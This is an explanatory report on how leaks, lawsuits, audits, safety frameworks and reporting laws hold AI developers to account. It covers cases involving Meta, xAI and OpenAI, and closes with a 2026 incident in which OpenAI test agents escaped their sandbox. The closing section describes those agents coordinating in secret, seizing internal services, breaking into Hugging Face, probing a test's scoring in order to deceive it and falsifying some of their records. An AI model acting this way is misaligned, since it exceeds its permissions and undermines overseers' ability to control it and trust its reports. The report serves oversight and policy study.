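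The other terms may matter more. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them overnight unless a parent agrees otherwise, and must stop offering them cosmetic surgery filters. It must also accept an independent auditor with extensive access to information, who may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Auditors of AI developers in Illinois will have no explicit right to do the same.

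In Meta's case, a leak helped to start an investigation, the investigation led to a lawsuit, and the lawsuit produced an audit. Each step made the next more likely, as one would expect of complements in the strict sense. The whole sequence took five years, but within the first two weeks publicity alone had led Facebook to pause its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13.

### Meta's chatbot rules

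On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's AI chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. The chatbots could therefore have passed an audit of whether they followed company policy. The leak proved that Meta had deliberately permitted the behaviour and that the chatbots weren't simply malfunctioning. To claim damages, a claimant would also need to show that one of these conversations had harmed a child.

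Officials didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day and asked Meta for drafts of the rules and the names of those responsible. Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies to warn them against harming children. The newspaper article was about Meta, but it also led to questions for most of Meta's main competitors. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested chatbots and protected young users. The Commission used a power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

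The leaked rules had shown what Meta allowed, and New Mexico's lawsuit then began to show who had decided to allow it and who had objected. In January 2026 the state filed internal messages in which Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots for minors. The state said Zuckerberg had resisted tighter controls. Meta accused New Mexico of selecting documents to give a false impression.

### The engineer who sued xAI

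Devin Kim was one of the first employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. In June 2026 he sued both companies in California, claiming that xAI had dismissed him for raising concerns about its chatbot Grok. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, refused to introduce it. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on safety. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

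Kim repeated his account under questioning by New York's city council in October. According to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, he testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He also said that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. A SpaceX manager told the council that she didn't know about Kim's dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards that she believed the manager was lying, but neither her opinion nor Kim's testimony is a finding of fact.

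SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect more than three months after Kim lost his job, so he has to rely on older Californian law. That law mainly protects employees who report something they reasonably believe to be illegal, which is probably why he argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law. He has to present a warning about danger as a report of illegal conduct. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described the same difficulty in their 2024 open letter.

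Nobody had leaked xAI's files, so the disclosure consists of Kim's own account. If a court believes him, that account fully supports his claim about his dismissal, but so far it has only publicised the risks from Grok. In discovery he could ask for the presentation he never gave, any test results he had cited and the messages about firing him. Those documents could reveal a dangerous practice before it hurt anyone, which an ordinary liability claim can't do.

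The court would still have to decide why xAI fired Kim, not whether Grok was safe, so the verdict would provide little evidence about the quality of xAI's safety work. Kim could win even if his fears about Grok were exaggerated, because the law protects reasonable mistakes, or lose despite being right about Grok, because xAI had another reason to dismiss him.

He also had unusual leverage because he sued three days before SpaceX planned to go public, when a company has strong reasons to avoid bad news. The timing is no reason to disbelieve him, but engineers at companies that aren't about to go public may find it harder to get the same attention.

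### Lawsuits by ChatGPT users and their families

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and encouraged him to harm himself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* combines strict product liability with negligence, so the family could win on some claims without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam misused the product and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

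The family discovered their claim without a leak, because they had his conversations with ChatGPT. A chatbot leaves victims better evidence than most products do, since the user's account holds a full record of what it told them. But the record doesn't show why OpenAI designed the system as it did or what its staff knew. The family relied partly on former employees for that information. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the launch of the GPT-4o model to compete with Google, making proper safety testing impossible. The family also says that several of the company's leading safety researchers left soon afterwards.

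Adam's family also used a document that OpenAI had published itself. Developers release a "system card" with each major model to describe how they tested it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the family uses the card for GPT-5, a later model, to argue that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single, isolated messages. Users in distress tend to have long conversations, so good scores on those tests might be weak evidence that the model was safe for them. The family also says that OpenAI's moderation tool rated the last photograph Adam sent as having a 0% risk of self-harm.

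If the allegation is true, OpenAI's tests, like Meta's published figures, could have been accurate and still have measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's disclosure helped the family identify this weakness without a whistleblower. Transparency rules can therefore support liability claims in much the same way as leaks do, as long as the published document describes the method in enough detail.

Later claimants have relied more on statements by OpenAI's staff. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both quote Jan Leike's warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, wrote this in a public post when he resigned in May 2024. Both complaints also quote an employee who complained anonymously to the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had planned the launch party for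 GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe.

Lines also quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, on Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". The quotation came out of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Sutskever answered deposition questions about the private memo to board members where he had written it. A jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026, but discovery can help other claimants even when the person who obtained it loses.

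These statements make the complaints more vivid, but they prove less than they seem to. The hurried tests that the anonymous employee described were meant mainly to detect catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons. They might not have revealed a risk to a suicidal teenager even if OpenAI had spent months on them. Even if a court accepted that Altman habitually lied, that would not make ChatGPT a defective product. On present evidence, the former employees have supplied a motive and much publicity, but no proof that OpenAI knew of the specific danger.

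OpenAI's own account of a mistake comes closer to proof. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. It then admitted in a published explanation that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had gone ahead because other tests and user trials looked good. The update came out two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it matters only to later cases, in which a claimant could use the explanation to show that OpenAI had some warning. The explanation was in effect a voluntary incident report, and OpenAI's lawyers may advise it to be less candid next time.

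Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. Their attorneys general allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, much as other states had argued against Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits. On 16 October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

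Besides safer chatbots for teenagers, some of the states want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A court may well decide that consumer protection law doesn't allow such a restriction. The request shows how lawyers might use a common, provable harm to gain some control over a rarer, larger one, as Weil hoped to do with punitive damages. OpenAI replied that it had already introduced protections such as parental controls and would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

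### Contracts, settlements and missing records

Many employees have signed agreements not to disclose confidential information or criticise their employer. In March 2025, at Meta's request, an arbitrator ordered a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to stop promoting her memoir about the company because of an agreement she had signed when she left. The book became a bestseller, but few engineers could take that risk. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. By then OpenAI had begun to remove non-disparagement terms. Laws that protect disclosures to an official do not usually protect an employee who gives the same file to a journalist or a victim's lawyer.

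Settlements can also keep evidence from the public, because documents produced in discovery usually stay confidential until one side files them in court or shows them to a jury. Bloomberg Government notes that a judge let most of the claims proceed in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms. TikTok and Snap also settled with K.G.M. before her trial. The families were entitled to end years of litigation, but other users learned much less about those companies than about Meta. The states' settlement with Meta was less secret because its terms are public and it followed a week of testimony.

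Private lawsuits also require an injured person. Adam Raine's parents could sue because their son had died, and K.G.M. could sue because a jury could assess what had happened to her. If an AI developer switches off the monitoring of a powerful model and nothing goes wrong, no member of the public has a claim for damages, even if an engineer leaks the details. State attorneys general can sometimes sue over a misleading statement even if no one was injured, but the developer must have made a statement that can be compared with the facts.

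Leaks may also make companies more careful about what they record. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported claims by current and former Meta researchers that, after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality. A presentation from November 2021 advised researchers to involve lawyers in sensitive work, so that it might stay confidential, and to avoid words such as "illegal". Meta denied suppressing research and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety.

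The following month, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled on similar evidence. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter findings to limit the company's liability, and held that Meta couldn't use legal privilege to withhold those communications from the city's attorney general. Meta said that the exchanges were routine legal advice and that nobody had destroyed any findings. The ruling concerned evidence and didn't decide the case, but it is some of the best evidence that the incentive to stop looking for risks, which economists can derive in theory, affects real companies.

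Haugen can't have caused all of this caution, because Meta ended Project Mercury the year before she copied anything. But if companies do write less down after a leak, the first whistleblower strengthens lawsuits over the next few years and weakens those that depend on records made later. AI developers are at an earlier stage than Meta, since they still publish system cards and their researchers still argue about safety in messages that a court could order the companies to hand over. A company that expects those records mainly to help its opponents can move the arguments into meetings with lawyers, much as Target ran part of its data breach investigation through its lawyers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to keep the discussions behind those summaries.

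## Audits and published safety commitments at AI companies

An auditor with enough access could read a developer's internal arguments about risk before a model hurt anyone, without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. Few outside assessments of AI have that much access today. According to Brundage and colleagues, most rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer shares more, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and how much is published.

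### The frontier auditing proposal

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors examine the whole company, not just one model at a time. Auditors would see a model's internal workings and how it was trained, as well as how the company divides up its computing power and its records of safety decisions. They could also interview staff.

Records of computing power can settle disputes about whether a company kept a safety commitment. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling very capable AI. People familiar with the work later told *Fortune* that the team never received that much. An auditor with the records could have checked whether they were right.

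The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as dependence on chatbots. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally, like the one the auditor missed in the hypothetical Calder example. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, or an AI system might summarise them. An AI summary would be a weak safeguard if the developer supplied the system.

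Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by "AI Assurance Level", from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors have more access to private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only AAL-4 would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company.

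For the next few years, even a good audit will work best on companies that are honest but careless. A company that deliberately deceives an AAL-2 auditor might get away with it unless an employee speaks up. This is a strong reason to expect whistleblower channels and audits to work well together, at least until auditors can detect deception on their own.

The proposal also relies on institutions that don't exist yet. It calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after Enron, to inspect accounting firms. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments would require audits in their contracts with AI companies and insist that those companies carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Researchers and auditors who acted in good faith and followed good practice would get some legal protection.

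Until such institutions exist, a developer could choose a shallow audit from a friendly firm. This is harder to prevent because the proposal needs many good new auditors quickly. Some of its authors work for organisations that test models or insure AI companies and might gain from wider auditing. They may be too hopeful about how fast the profession can grow, though their affiliations are no reason to dismiss their account of what today's assessments miss.

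### What the companies promise

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises only if the promises are clear. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage the most severe risks. Twelve did so, and six other signatories did not.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, how it reduces them and who is in charge. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment and 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we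 will".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious standard, and young industries rarely manage risk as well as nuclear power does. Comparing the companies is more informative. A framework that combined the best answer any company gave on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

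The companies' commitments have large gaps in the areas where it would be easiest to appear safe without being safe. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown dangers, and the other three scored no more than 10%. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Only two firmly committed to an outside review of whether they follow their own framework.

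| Company | Overall score | Outside review in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | Audits of compliance every year |
| Anthropic | 34% | Reviews of compliance about once a year, limited to whether it followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | 33% | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
| Cohere | 8% | Outside security testing |
| Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | 16–21% | Mentions of outside expertise, but no firm commitment to an audit |

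Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company. G42 came third overall and had the highest score for outside audits. The researchers disclose SaferAI's role and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring. They also note that ambitious promises may be easier to make for a company further from the frontier, because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

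The scores measure promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results in its draft framework. A company could also earn points for promising an audit and then hire an incompetent auditor. If customers or insurers relied on these scores, companies would have a reason to improve their written commitments before their safety work, much as the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example drill pupils for the test.

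### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its experience since July 2023 shows the risk of giving responsibility for an audit law to an agency that is poorly equipped to enforce it.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Every year, an independent auditor must calculate how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Employers only have to publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

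For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, and only 11 had both. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it didn't apply to them. The researchers use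 the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell a violation from a legitimate exemption.

Even a company that wants a thorough audit may struggle to get one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent the software, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect its code or training data.

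The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, and perhaps most, tools on the market score below that. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. One employer had posted a report with low ratios for two groups and taken it down before the students began their search.

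*Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may have advised some employers not to publish their audits. A bad audit gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence of discrimination, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. If, for example, publishing a bad result adds a 1% chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit, its expected cost is $100,000. If the city catches one in twenty employers that don't publish and imposes a full year of maximum fines, the expected cost of not publishing is about $27,000. Publishing would be cheaper only if the city caught more than 18% of these employers.

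In this example, liability makes the audit law less effective by giving employers a reason to hide what an audit finds. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since employers with bad results may have stopped using the software, as lawmakers intended. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

The city was unlikely to catch many silent employers. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. The department was taking an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints. But rejected applicants seldom know whether software influenced the decision, let alone whether the law covers that software, so a lack of complaints is poor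 evidence that employers are complying.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked what 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. As with the factory audits in Gujarat, a second, independent check showed how little the first had caught.

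The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask companies to demonstrate their tools. In 2026 a new commissioner, Sam Levine, arrived from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. A more capable department should find more of the defects in published audits. It will have a harder time with employers that publish nothing, because they can still claim that the law doesn't apply to them.

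Laws on frontier AI avoid some of these mistakes. California's act determines which developers it covers mainly by their training compute and revenue, which a company can't easily reinterpret. Illinois will require annual audits from a small number of well-known developers, so a missing report should be obvious. But like New York City, Illinois requires an audit without setting a level of safety that the model must reach.

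### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires companies to commission audits, but a much stronger regulator enforces it. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the act. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The European Commission can also run its own investigation of a platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

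The Commission opened its first major case, against the social network X, in December 2023, almost a year before the large platforms published their first audit reports in November 2024. By July 2024 it had reached the preliminary view that X's paid blue tick misled users about who was verified, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate and that it was obstructing researchers who wanted public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over the same three failings.

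Other investigations continued after the first audits. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data, and that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly hard for users to report illegal content. The companies could still contest these findings.

The X case shows that a regulator with its own investigators and large fines can enforce a law without relying on an audit. It doesn't show that auditors are useless or would have missed these failings. When anyone can see a defect by using a website, audits and Commission investigations are probably substitutes under the strict test. They are more likely to be complements when a defect appears only in a company's internal files, because the Commission could use an auditor's report to decide which documents to demand. Most of the serious risks from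 frontier AI are of this less visible kind.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

American states have no frontier AI regulator comparable to the Commission, so they depend more on what companies promise. Developers that broke their promises used to face little more than bad publicity. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Five weeks after this requirement took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it.

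OpenAI's framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February, was the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity, meaning it might help someone cause serious damage. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued this rating triggered the framework's requirement for safeguards in case the model itself deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

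OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had not shown such autonomy in tests, and OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

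The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's highest scores on measures of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

An outsider can read the framework and judge what it requires. If OpenAI's reading is right, however, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which an outsider can't settle because much of the evidence is inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group is part of OpenAI, and Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it. An auditor with access to the test results and the group's discussions could judge whether the conclusion about autonomy was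 reasonable. The Attorney General could then act on that judgement, and the company would have more to fear from a critical audit than it does now.

This dispute illustrates how these mechanisms can reinforce one another even without a ruling. SB 53 gave the framework legal force, outsiders could see in the safety report how OpenAI had interpreted it, and the Midas Project compared the two, all without a leak or an injured victim. The likely penalty is still small. The act allows up to $1 million per violation, but it isn't clear what counts as one violation, which is why Nolan could report that a fine might run into the millions.

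### Do enforceable promises make companies promise less?

Critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise only because the promise was fairly specific. Developers' lawyers can now cite the dispute as an example of why a vague framework is safer for the company.

Several companies have weakened their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In the February version, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version, it said only that it "may" do such things. xAI also dropped specific danger thresholds, including those for cybersecurity, which Grok 4 had already exceeded.

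Google DeepMind made similar changes in September 2025. Its previous framework had named the internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, while the new version referred to an "appropriate governance function". One of its danger thresholds changed from AI that doubled the recent pace of progress in AI research to AI "substantially accelerating" that progress. The new version also allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing the model's risk with that of competitors' models. If several companies base their standards on one another's, one company lowering its standards can lead the rest to lower theirs.

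In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Unlike the other two companies, it published a long explanation, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

These changes fit the worry about enforceable promises, but their dates suggest that the law wasn't the main cause. xAI and Google DeepMind made their changes before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 framework omitted its earlier promise of a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, months before the California bill covered frameworks. Companies may have expected regulation, but competition was reason enough to want more freedom.

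Anthropic's change is weaker evidence for the worry than its timing suggests. It came after SB 53 took effect, but the promise to pause was in Anthropic's older, voluntary policy. The company had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet the Californian requirement. Competition is therefore a more likely explanation than fear of a fine, although a misleading promise in a voluntary policy could also cause legal trouble. The two documents still support the worry in another way, because a company can keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that a state can enforce, and Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's voluntary policy to be the more comprehensive of the two.

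There is also a reasonable argument for promising less, because a company that has promised to stop if a model crosses a certain line has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Rigid rules can therefore distort the assessments they depend on. OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.3-Codex could have come under this pressure, since a finding of long-range autonomy would have required extra safeguards, although no public evidence shows that the pressure changed the result.

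Weaker promises may protect people better than stronger ones if companies are more likely to keep them. If a voluntary promise would prevent $10 million of harm but the company keeps it only 30% of the time, it prevents $3 million of harm on average. If a law raises that rate to 90%, the public is better off with any promise that would prevent more than about $3.3 million of harm when kept. Nobody has measured how much such laws weaken AI companies' promises or how much more often they make companies keep them, but xAI's missing model card suggests that voluntary promises can protect people much less than they appear to.

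Lawmakers can limit how much companies shrink their commitments by setting part of the content themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria, so a signatory can't escape an inconvenient duty by deleting it from its framework. California leaves the content to the developer, but a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That rule would have required xAI and Google DeepMind to explain their changes, as Anthropic did. However, the California act sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it.

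## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a much more serious failure in July 2026, five months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. AI agents that it was testing left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A reporting law, outside investigators, employees and the courts could all play a part in the response, so the incident is the best opportunity so far to see whether each helped the others.

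### Who learned what, and from whom

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | Who learned what | How |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices test agents messaging one another and using the internet without permission | By observing the agents |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff link suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills and advise that the test needn't stop | Automatic alert |
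| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software service | Automatic alert |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off an intruder it can't identify | Its own monitoring |
| 16 July | The public learns that an autonomous AI system attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its data | Hugging Face's announcement |
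| 19 July | OpenAI notices unusual agent activity on its own systems but doesn't connect it with Hugging Face | Automatic alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face realise they are probably investigating the same attack | By comparing stolen login details |
| 21 July | The public learns that OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI's announcement |

OpenAI had three warnings before the attack. After the second, its staff let the test continue. After the third, they took the affected service offline, but tests of hacking skills resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise that the agents were working together, although another team had seen them exchanging messages in May. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

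Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, recalls that many experts assumed it was a foreign government. OpenAI got in touch the day after the announcement, and the two companies could compare evidence quickly once OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored. OpenAI might have traced the attack without the announcement, but it would probably have taken longer.

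### The gap in the reporting laws

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell California about the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody died or was hurt, and nothing suggests the damage came near $1 billion. The only kind of reportable incident that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer, and KQED reads SB 53 as excluding safety tests like OpenAI's.

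That reading is disputable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Bailey concluded that the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in 2027, wouldn't have required a report either.

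A broader definition would have made little difference to the announcement on 21 July, because OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection. It could have mattered more two weeks earlier, if it had required a developer to report that its agents had taken control of the developer's own systems. California's 15-day deadline for reporting the 5 July discovery would then have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An official who read the report that day would have had no power to stop the tests, but could have asked why OpenAI had resumed them.

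On 21 August OpenAI asked California to widen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and wanted stronger security requirements throughout development. A duty to monitor would also improve incident reporting, because developers would miss fewer incidents.

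OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, warning that small companies couldn't afford to comply. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could be too expensive for small companies and protect OpenAI from competition, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. The objection is weaker if the new requirements, like SB 53's main ones, apply only to large developers.

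Two days after OpenAI's announcement, six members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Such audits could have helped if they had covered the environment in which OpenAI ran its tests as well as the models.

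The other two proposals would probably not have prevented the attack. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that threatened human life or the economy. But OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so officials wouldn't have known to give the order. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed that the National Security Agency test powerful models before their release, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

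By early December, none of these proposals had become law. California had enacted SB 813 in September, but it does not require developers to hire an auditor.

### What the outside review could see

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside review by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether they tried to hide their actions. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had investigated the attack or whether its planned fixes would work.

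*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. METR gives an official starting date of 26 June, but says that nearly all the records it reviewed came from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore had little chance to examine the three warnings OpenAI had missed.

Within these limits, the review added a good deal. It found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had initially suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of their records. The falsifications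 were all small, but they are a warning to any auditor who relies on such records. The seven questions also covered the agents' instructions, whereas Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report omits the specific prompt.

The investigators' findings improved as OpenAI gave them more access. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises and provided about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. It then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and they reviewed about 1,300 records. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If the review had ended after two days, its findings would probably have included this mistake.

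The investigators acknowledge that they couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, and that they had to ask OpenAI for any data they wanted. To check whether the data were complete, they tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

The records were also far too long to read, so the investigators used AI agents for most of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Nothing suggests that this biased the results, but the agents did miss some of the falsified records. If the attacking and analysing agents shared a weakness, the investigators would have had trouble noticing it.

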